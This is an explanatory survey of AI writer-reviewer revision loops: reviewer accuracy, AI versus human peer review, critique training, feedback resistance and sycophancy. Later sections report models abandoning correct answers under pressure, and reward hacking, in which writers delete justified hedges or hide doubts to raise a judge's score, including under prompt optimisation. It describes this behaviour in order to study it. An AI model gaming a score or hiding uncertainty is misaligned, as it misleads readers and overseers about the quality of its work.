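*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared models that debated their answers with models that revised them alone. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 66.7% by revising alone and 60.7% by debating. The other two models did at least as well alone as in debate on the same questions. Both methods beat a single attempt.

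*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, but its losses on some questions cancelled most of its gains on others. Earlier research it reviews suggests debate helps most when the first answers are wrong in different ways. If the agents begin with the same mistake, discussion gives them no new reason to correct it.

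For a report, the closest equivalents to a vote are to have several agents write separate drafts and a reviewer choose the best, or to collect independent comments and send them to one writer. Both avoid the extra computation of having agents answer each other, and are worth trying before adding a debate.

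## How well AI reviewers find real faults

A revision loop depends on whether the reviewers' comments are right, however the reviewers are arranged. A good reviewer notices faults, locates them, ranks them by seriousness, and doesn't invent them. Suppose a report says that a company's sales rose 40%, from 2 million one year to 2.6 million the next. The true rise is 30%. A reviewer that calls the sales figures unreliable has noticed the fault, and one that quotes the sentence and objects to the 40% has also located it. A good reviewer ranks this error above a clumsy heading and below a conclusion that the evidence contradicts, and it doesn't object to the correct sales figures.

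A reviewer can be good at catching errors but bad at recognizing correct work. In Tanveer's experiment with mathematics problems, a reviewer using the same model as the writer caught most of the wrong answers but also rejected about a third of the right ones.

### Precision and recall

A reviewer's *precision* is the share of its comments that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of the real faults that it finds. If a draft has 10 real faults and a reviewer makes 12 comments, 6 of which correctly identify different faults, the reviewer's precision is 50% and its recall is 60%.

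precision = correct comments / all comments = 6 / 12 = 50%

recall = real faults found / all real faults = 6 / 10 = 60%

Half of the comments are wrong, and four faults go unmentioned. Either measure is easy to raise on its own. A reviewer that makes only its safest comment will have high precision, and one that objects to every sentence will have high recall. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only when both are high:

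F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 55%. None of these numbers reflects how serious each fault is. The four missed faults could all be misplaced commas, or one of them could be an invented source.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because somebody has to know about every fault in the draft. Song solved this by planting the faults, and a single review caught 37% of them with Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% with GPT-5.4. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a writer makes. Researchers can instead use expert reviews as the reference, but experts miss faults too. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, compared GPT-5 Pro's evaluations of research papers with those of paid experts, and treated the experts as a "high-quality but noisy" reference. If a model spots a fault that the experts overlooked, this kind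 of comparison can make a correct comment look invented.

### Real faults and invented ones

A reviewer that comments more will usually find more real faults but also report more false ones. The best-known early demonstration is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors created training examples by inserting bugs into such code and writing the comments that a good reviewer would have made. On naturally occurring bugs, human raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

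OpenAI's system could adjust this balance. It generated many critiques of the same program, each quoting the passages it objected to, and chose one using a score:

score = predicted human rating + k × number of quoted passages

The first term came from a second model trained on people's ratings of critiques. A larger k led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

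Newer reviewing systems differ widely on the same balance. CMU Paper Reviewer, Carnegie Mellon University's tool for reviewing research papers, comes with a comparison on 78 papers. The values in the last two columns below are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the published averages.

| System | Comments per paper | Precision | Good comments | Bad comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
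| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

OpenAIReview made more than twice as many good comments as the CMU tool, but an author would also have had to deal with about eight bad ones per paper. The CMU tool had its best F1, 58.6%, in a version that could make up to 15 comments, so its most cautious setting did not give the best balance of precision and recall. The tool's own developers made the comparison. The three systems also differ in more than the number of comments they make, which may be why precision barely fell between 11 comments and 19.

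### AI reviews against paid experts

Human reviewers also invent faults. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 unpublished manuscripts and found more false claims in the human reviews.

The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help university staff improve a paper before submitting it to a journal. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews, which made 134 pairs. These experts set a high standard. In a survey answered by 74 authors, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high, and former journal editors called the reviews among the best they had seen.

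Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript under two conditions, one with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and the other with a specially written prompt and web search. The main judge was GPT-5.5, from a different developer. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing that one of the reviews came from an AI.

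| Test | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by GPT-5.5, out of 134 pairs | 132 | 0 |
| Preferred by the editors, out of 30 judgements | 26 | 4 |
| Wrong claims about the manuscript | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) gives the counts. In the two remaining pairs, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. King and Worthington also had GPT-5.5 compare the reviews in seven areas, including methods, weaknesses and sources. It chose the AI review in at least 87% of pairs in each area.

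Neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors had read the manuscripts when they chose the better review, so a confident comment about a fault that did not exist could have counted in a review's favour. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the AI review still won at least 132 pairs when GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript, and the proportion of wrong claims in the AI reviews was about a third of that in the human reviews. A preference for AI prose does not seem to explain the result either. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in AI style, and also when they compared only reviews of similar length.

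The 5.5% counts only claims that evidence in the manuscript contradicted. The audit left unverifiable claims in the total, and a claim can be true without pointing to a fault, so the figure doesn't imply a precision of 94.5%. The study gives no figure for recall because nobody listed all the faults in the manuscripts.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, raises other objections: the sample included little qualitative research, a language model produced the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The last objection matters most for judging whether comments were correct, because an editor from another field might miss a plausible mistake. Erz still considers language models excellent at reviewing papers and uses them before sending work to colleagues.

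King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions improved the papers, which someone building a revision loop would need to know. The manuscripts they studied also came from university researchers. Reviewers in a loop read papers written by AI, and AI reviewers have done less well on those.

### Studies that point both ways

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, which disagree. In one, which covered 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI. They rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria.

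The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The variety of points in a review is closer to a measure of recall, while a quality rating may also reward the review for being clear and constructive. The studies also used different papers and models, which may also contribute to the disagreement.

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that used several stages and external tools to review all 22,977 papers in less than a day. The conference added these reviews to the human ones. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy and research suggestions, among other qualities, though they knew from labels which reviews were by AI. On a benchmark, the system also found more scientific weaknesses than a simpler AI reviewer, which fits the earlier evidence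 that tools and a good procedure matter as well as the model.

### Choosing between research proposals

AI reviewers look much weaker when they have to say which of two pieces of work is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the scores of all the other models were consistent with guessing.

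Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions about safety research. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

This selection affects how to read the 77%. Before any discussion or selection, the researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, so they were close to chance too. The benchmark contains the cases where people could see a clear difference, and the models had trouble even with those.

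Newer models were not always better judges. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both came out after Fable 5 but scored lower. With so few pairs, some of the difference may be luck.

Two biases explain some of the failures. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals, the probability that a model assigned to its preferred one changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. That is only about three more pairs judged correctly, but a reviewer of reports could easily have the same bias and reward a draft for following the request even when its argument is poor.

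More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement argued that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. The scores are therefore a better measure of quick judgements than of what a reviewer could do with tools and time.

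### How a good reviewer can choose badly

A review consists of separate comments, many of which the reviewer can check against the text. The writer can use the good comments and ignore the rest. But a choice between two proposals allows only one answer, which depends on how much each strength and weakness matters.

Suppose proposal A has five small faults, such as a missing reference and an unclear chart, while proposal B has one serious fault, an experiment that cannot answer its question. A reviewer that reports all six faults and nothing else has perfect precision and recall. If it then picks the proposal with fewer faults, it will choose B, the worse proposal.

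In TASTE's human discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. Misreading caused 17%, and it is the only one of these three causes that careful reading can prevent. In academic publishing, Turner similarly sees AI reviews as useful for improving a paper but wants an accountable editor to decide whether a journal should publish it.

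For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. They compared how well a model could produce a good answer, tell a good answer from a bad one, and state what was wrong with the bad one. Their results suggested that even large models contained information about faults that they could not or did not put into words. Even so, people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

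King and Worthington's results suggest that models have since become much better at stating faults. TASTE does not show that they have become worse at recognising them, because choosing the more promising research project is much harder than spotting a bad summary. But together the two studies are a reason to test a reviewer's comments and its verdicts separately. A low score with a vague critique may reflect a real fault that the reviewer did not describe, and a detailed critique may come with an inaccurate verdict.

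### What missed and invented faults do to a loop

A fault the reviewer misses will usually remain after the revision, as most did in RefineBench. When the reviewer invents a fault, the writer is led to change something that was right. In the example with 12 comments, a writer that followed every comment perfectly would leave four faults in the draft and make six needless changes. Some of those changes would be harmless, but replacing a correct figure creates a new fault.

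Precision also falls as the draft improves, even if the reviewer stays the same. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of the faults on average and always makes six wrong comments. With 10 faults in the draft, about half of its comments are correct. With two faults left, it makes an average of 1.2 correct comments and six wrong ones, a precision of about 17%. This is another reason review helps good drafts less than poor ones.

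For factual claims, it makes sense for the reviewer to list everything that looks doubtful and for a second step to check each objection against the source, dropping those the source does not support. Training can also teach a reviewer to invent fewer faults, but this filter works with any model. The filter does not help with style or structure, which cannot be checked against a source. For these, a short list of the most serious problems is safer, because each extra comment is more likely to be a matter of taste.

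The reviewer also needs instructions for ranking faults. Without them, it may give a missing reference the same weight as a conclusion that does not follow. A builder can set the order of importance in the rubric, for example by placing false claims and unsupported conclusions above gaps in coverage, and those above wording. The builder can test whether the reviewer follows that order by planting one serious fault and several trivial ones in a good draft and checking which comment comes first.

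## Writing critiques that the writer can carry out

A revision may leave a fault in place even when the reviewer correctly identified it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a writer model that did worse with the critique that looked better. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (8 and 32 billion weights), reviewed the same draft, and Qwen3-8B revised it once with each critique.

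The smaller reviewer asked for a few local changes, such as a former rival for the hero and an ending that showed what the journey meant to other people. The writer added the rival and had villagers take up the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace. The larger reviewer asked for a redesign in which the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue worked together. The writer added a few symbols and improved one exchange of dialogue, but left the rival out of the climax. A judging model rated the larger reviewer's critique higher (9.00 out of 10, against 8.33 for the smaller reviewer's) but rated how well the writer followed it much lower (3.50 against 8.75).

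The redesign was more than this writer could manage in one revision. The writer added scattered symbols, which satisfied the critique's wording but not its purpose. A comment can also be too vague. If the reviewer had written only that calligraphy should matter more, the writer could have just mentioned ink and brushes more often.

Sometimes the writer lacks the information it needs to carry out a critique. In another case, the larger reviewer asked the writer to name recent studies in a report on quantum computing. The writer had only the draft and the critique to work from, and it added citations that Kim and colleagues call weakly grounded. A reviewer that asks for a source should therefore supply it or make sure the writer can search for it. Kim and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the pattern, so the cases don't show how common it is.

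### The parts of a usable comment

A comment is easier to carry out and to check if it has five parts. The example uses the report with the wrong sales figure.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Locates the fault | "Sales rose 40%, from 2 million to 2.6 million" |
| Fault | Explains what is wrong | The percentage does not match the two sales figures |
| Evidence | Lets the writer check the comment | The company's annual report confirms both figures, and 0.6 / 2 = 30% |
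| Required change | Describes what the revision must achieve | Change 40% to 30% here and in the summary, and correct any conclusion that relies on it |
| Importance | Tells the writer what to fix first | Must fix: the main conclusion depends on sales growth |

The evidence matters most when the reviewer may be wrong. The writer can tell from the arithmetic alone that the sentence contradicts itself, but needs the annual report to know that the percentage is the number to change.

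A critique should usually describe the result it requires and leave the wording to the writer. A wrong figure has only one acceptable correction, so the reviewer can supply it. For a weak argument, "answer the objection that the sample was too small" tells the writer what to fix and lets them decide how, while "strengthen this section" could lead them to use more confident language without adding support.

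A reviewer should split a large change into smaller requests. The reviewer of the martial-arts story could have first asked for the rival to take part in the final fight, then checked the result before asking for a new ending. This takes an extra round, but the writer is more likely to complete each request.

Kim and colleagues' judge rated critiques on similar qualities, namely whether they were specific, actionable, accurate about the draft, focused on the most important problems, broad enough and constructive. The redesign scored well on these, so a comment can have all five parts and still be too hard for a particular writer to carry out.

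### Better critiques and better writers

To find out how often this matters, Kim and colleagues ran two experiments on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a collection of writing assignments. In one, they replaced the reviewer with a larger model and kept the draft and writer the same. In the other, they kept the draft and critique the same and had a larger model revise the draft. The table shows four of the nine comparisons, and all changes are on a 10-point scale.

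| Change | Critique quality | How well the writer followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from Qwen3-8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Reviewer from Llama 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Writer from Qwen3-8B to 32B | Same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Writer from Llama 8B to 70B | Same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Across all nine, a larger reviewer added 0.02 to 0.15 points to the improvement, and a larger writer added 0.31 to 0.56. If only one of the two models can be large, this favours making it the writer.

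The comparison is not quite even, though. The judge rated the larger reviewers' critiques only slightly better, so the experiment doesn't show what a much better critique would do. A larger writer can also improve a small model's draft without a critique. The higher ratings for following the critique suggest that this doesn't fully explain the improvement, but the experiment had no condition in which the larger writers revised without a critique.

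### TAIScore and the training of a reviewer

If a critique's value depends on the writer, training a reviewer to produce impressive critiques may be a mistake. Rewarding the reviewer whenever the revision is better is also flawed, because the writer may have improved the text while ignoring the critique. Kim and colleagues designed a reward called TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) to avoid both problems.

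A judging model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It gives four scores from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable
- whether the revision follows it
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique was about
- whether the critique and the revision stay faithful to the task

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The four earlier scores are meant to guide the final score.

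The reviewer in training was Qwen3-8B. It wrote four critiques of each draft, and the same writer revised the draft once with each critique. The training method, GRPO, turned the four rewards into relative scores:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the four rewards) / their standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the TAIScore of critique i. If the rewards are 4, 6, 6 and 8, training makes critiques like the fourth more likely and critiques like the first less likely. All four critiques respond to the same draft and go to the same writer, so the differences in reward mostly reflect the critiques.

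Kim and colleagues then used the trained reviewer to train the writer, another copy of Qwen3-8B. They collected revisions that a judge, which did not see the critiques, preferred to the original drafts. They used direct preference optimization to make the writer more likely to produce text like those revisions. In the full version, they trained the reviewer and the writer in turn for three rounds, so the reviewer could adapt as the writer improved.

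The writer's first drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench before any training. The middle column below shows its score after one revision, and the last column shows its score after training on revisions.

| Source of the critique | After one revision | After training the writer |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve | 73.30 | – |
| Generic advice, the same for every draft | 73.34 | – |
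| Critique of a different draft | 72.88 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, without extra training | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B reviewer rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B reviewer rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B reviewer rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| The same, with reviewer and writer trained in turn | – | 76.72 |

The small trained reviewer beat an untrained one about 15 times its size. The larger reviewer raised the writer's score by only half a point over no critique, which may be the more useful result for a builder who can't train a model. Generic advice added almost nothing, whereas in Self-Refine's test on acronyms it brought most of the gain. Giving the writer a critique meant for another draft led to worse results than giving it no critique.

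Matching the reviewer to the writer also helped. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points when trained with a reviewer that had learned with Qwen3-8B as its writer, compared with 2.29 points when the reviewer had learned with Llama-3.2-3B and 2.75 with Qwen3-4B. A builder who changes the writer should therefore retest the reviewer's instructions, even if the reviewer stays the same.

Models did almost all of the judging. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of the critiques and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78% of the pairs where neither judge gave a tie. Two models can share the same preferences, so the small human check is stronger evidence. Three students compared outputs for 50 tasks without knowing which system had produced them. The majority preferred the writer trained with TAIScore in 42 cases and the original writer in 3. They preferred training in turn over the single-stage version by 36 to 5, a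 clearer difference than the 0.76-point gap in the table.

### Feedback that is always correct

In these experiments, a poor critique could still have caused a poor revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that possibility by having a program write the feedback. Each of 19 models wrote texts that had to meet fixed requirements. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times.

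There were 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

- **Exact length:** the text must have an exact number of words and keep certain words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** the text must include given words, in some tasks at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional:** the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a range of lengths.

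A task counted as a success only if one draft met all its requirements at once.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
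| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts met the exact-length requirements, so nearly all of its success on them came from revision. At the low end, Qwen3 1.7B succeeded in 17.4% of tasks on average, even though the feedback was complete and correct. Model size predicted success poorly, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than a Qwen model four times as large.

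A model could do well because it starts with better drafts, so Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise identical drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the other model's in all six comparisons, so the difference was in how the models revised. When both models revised Qwen3 14B's drafts, for example, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen3 14B completed 15.8%.

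In single revisions, when the program's instructions ranged from removing 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words when shortening and add too few when expanding.

The model also produced an exact copy of an earlier draft in 84.8% of the failures on exact length, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional ones. The open models that the researchers ran themselves always chose the most probable next token, which may have encouraged the repetition. Among exact-length texts still failing after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 20 times lower if all the drafts were repeats than if none were. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, but a program can easily detect an identical draft, which is a good sign that the loop is stuck.

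One possible fix is to remove the earlier drafts and feedback from the writer's context, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. In selected cases where the writer was stuck on a text that had to be an exact length, this raised the chance of producing something new on the next revision by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

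On the other kinds of task, the effect varied by model, from 36 points more escapes from repetition to 61 points fewer. A reset can backfire if the writer repeated itself on its first revision, because resetting recreates the context that produced the repeat. If a fresh context doesn't help, it makes more sense to change the request, split it up or pass it to another writer.

### What a word count can show

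A program can check that a text has exactly 200 words and still includes "profit", but not that the text is true or worth reading. A writer could reach 200 words by deleting an important qualification, or keep "profit" in a sentence that now wrongly says the company made none. Jiang and colleagues note that their checks do not measure meaning or subjective quality.

The results are better evidence of how well models follow instructions than of how well they write. Counting words is awkward for a model that processes text in tokens, so one that can't act on "remove 12 words" may still be good at adding a missing price. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 don't show that those models can repair a weak argument, a task where even the reviewer may not know what a successful revision looks like.

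For a real report, a program should do the counting. The reviewer can then spend its comments on what was lost in the cut.

### Writers that resist correct critiques

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on questions with known answers, using feedback that explained the mistake in words. The writer models included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the critique. The writer could try each question ten times.

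When given good explanations, Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model's accuracy levelled off below what it would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Most of the progress came in the first two to four attempts.

Another model classified the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the writer failed to use a sound critique. Most of the others involved a faulty critique. Some of the 100% figures come from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so few failures remained to classify.

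"Resistance" may be a misleading word, since the category includes writers that tried to follow the critique and couldn't. The researchers looked for a cause but found no clear link to the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how familiar the subject was. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two answers even after learning that those answers were wrong.

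Making the Llama 4 models' answers more random helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but the models still fell short of the target. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a second writer may make a correction that the first keeps missing. RefineBench's strong results with guidance suggest that writers do better when feedback directly names the missing content.

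### Writers that give way to wrong critiques

A writer that accepts every comment has the opposite problem. The best-known early demonstration is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). Ten models answered classification questions, and a simulated user challenged each answer without giving evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

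The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but most first answers were right, so accuracy fell overall. Training an open model on artificial conversations of this kind reduced the drop in accuracy by 60%.

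Critiques in a loop usually come with reasons, and plausible reasons can mislead newer models too. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until seven models had answered correctly, then showed them an argument for a wrong answer. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers; GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by 7.1 points on average. The experiment turned off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models spot the flaw.

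A model that changes its answer when challenged may have rechecked its work or may have just given in. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged on an arithmetic problem, and then usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any work, and a contrary opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. How often a writer accepts comments is therefore a poor measure of whether it accepts the right ones.

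### Letting the writer dispute a comment

Telling the writer to stand its ground against bad comments can make it ignore good ones too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer when it was suggested by a user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct.

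| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was harder to mislead partly because it was harder to persuade of anything. Instructions against giving in to the user lowered both rates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several methods, including extra training. Yet Opus 5 carried out nearly all the checkable requests in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, so a writer can be reluctant to change a factual claim and still follow editing instructions well.

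*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures this trade-off in 23 open models that saw other models' answers. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest earlier method for reducing conformity helped the models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers when the others were wrong. But with that method, they corrected 15.3 percentage points fewer of their wrong answers when the others were right.

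The only method that improved both was having the models work through the question before deciding. They kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and corrected 9.6 points more of their wrong ones, but only in subjects where they could usually work out the answer. On obscure facts, which they could not derive, reasoning first had the same drawback as the other methods. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also found that general instructions to reason or reflect did not reliably prevent harmful changes.

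These results suggest that a writer should check a comment, using a source if necessary, before deciding whether to accept it. One way to organise this is as follows:

1. The writer reads the passage and the evidence, and repeats any calculation or opens the cited source.
2. It marks the comment as accepted, disputed or impossible to carry out.
3. If it disputes the comment, it must give a reason that someone can check, such as a line from the source or from the task instructions.
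4. A program or a separate model settles factual disputes by looking at the source. It sees both arguments but not who made them.
5. If nobody can settle a dispute, the passage stays as it is, and the system flags it for a person.

Suppose a draft says the company sold 2.6 million units, and the reviewer objects that the figure is 2.5 million. The writer opens the annual report, finds that 2.5 million is the figure for a different year, and quotes the line for the correct year. The comment is dropped after the separate check confirms the quotation.

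One reply from each side is enough. A longer argument gives the less steady model more chances to change its answer without new evidence. Confident language doesn't help either. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of right answers with a plain statement, 24.9% when it added a short reason and 18.6% when it claimed to be certain. Those reasons all supported wrong answers, so the writer has to check any evidence the critic offers.

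Sources can't settle disputes about taste. If the task instructions decide the matter, the reviewer's comment should cite them. Otherwise the writer can keep its version, since rewriting a sound paragraph to suit another model's preference takes work and has no clear benefit.

A writer can also usefully reply that a request is impossible to carry out. A writer that can't find a source then has an alternative to inventing one, and the reviewer knows to break up the request or supply what is missing.

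A builder can test the revision loop by giving the writer a mix of valid and false comments on the same drafts. If the writer accepts 19 of 20 valid comments but also 15 of 20 false ones, it is too compliant. If a new instruction reduces those figures to 10 and 5, the writer makes ten fewer false changes but also nine fewer good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what share of the reviewer's comments are usually valid.

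## When the writer learns to please the reviewer

A writer that follows its instructions well can still make a text worse if the reviewer's idea of quality differs from a reader's. Suppose the reviewer of a sales report favors confident language. It says the conclusion sounds hesitant, so the writer deletes "probably" and the score rises from 7 to 8. The evidence is still weak, but the reader no longer gets a warning about it.

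When the writer learns to please the reviewer, the score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. This is called *reward hacking*, a term from reinforcement learning. A revision loop doesn't change the model's weights, but like reinforcement learning, it repeatedly adjusts the output in response to an imperfect measure.

### Optimisation without training

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of raising a score: changing a model's weights, picking the best of several outputs, and rewriting the text that the model reads. All three can exploit a mistake in the scoring. If sₜ is the reviewer's score for a draft and qₜ is its real quality, the clearest sign of trouble is:

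sₜ₊₁ > sₜ while qₜ₊₁ < qₜ

A reviewer's scoring mistakes do harm only when they favour some kinds of draft over others and the writer can produce the favoured kind. A reviewer that gives every draft one extra point still ranks the drafts correctly. But if it overrates confident language, a writer can raise the score by deleting words like "probably".

A writer can learn to please the reviewer without either agent intending it. The reviewer objects to the faults it detects, the writer revises them, and the loop ends when the objections stop. Faults the reviewer misses survive every round, and wording it wrongly favors builds up. Deleting a justified "probably" might raise the score as much as finding a missing source, and it is much easier.

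Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, produced the effect by changing only a model's instructions. They used GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method described earlier, on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason why a link might be invalid. The grading model read the whole answer, so an honest list of doubts could lower the score. Under the optimised prompts, the model more often left out its doubts or explained them away. Across the tasks, scores generally rose and true quality generally fell. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser to look for such loopholes, so the results don't show how often it would find them unprompted.

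*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes optimisers in working business systems that learned a judging model's preferred wording, which raised the scores without making the work more accurate.

### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Rajasekaran modelled Anthropic's writer and reviewer on a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It has two neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into, for example, pictures of faces. The *discriminator* looks at a picture and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph. Training improves both in turn, the discriminator at telling real from generated and the generator at fooling it. In mathematical form:

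min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real picture, z is the random input, G(z) is the generated picture, D is the discriminator's estimate, and E is an average. The discriminator makes the sum larger by giving real pictures high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator makes it smaller by producing pictures to which the discriminator gives high probabilities.

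Suppose the generator learns to blur backgrounds because the discriminator then classifies its pictures as real. In its next training steps, the discriminator receives blurred pictures labelled as generated and can learn to recognise them, so the blurring tends to stop working.

A revision loop usually has no such correction. The reviewer's weights and instructions stay the same from round to round, and it has no labelled examples to learn from, so a reviewer that overrates confident language will keep overrating it. A person can partly correct the reviewer between runs by reading its logs and changing its instructions, as Rajasekaran did.

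The two agents in a loop also have the same goal, because both are instructed to help produce a good text. A GAN's networks work against each other, so one network's success exposes the other's weakness. The danger in a loop is that the agents agree on something false.

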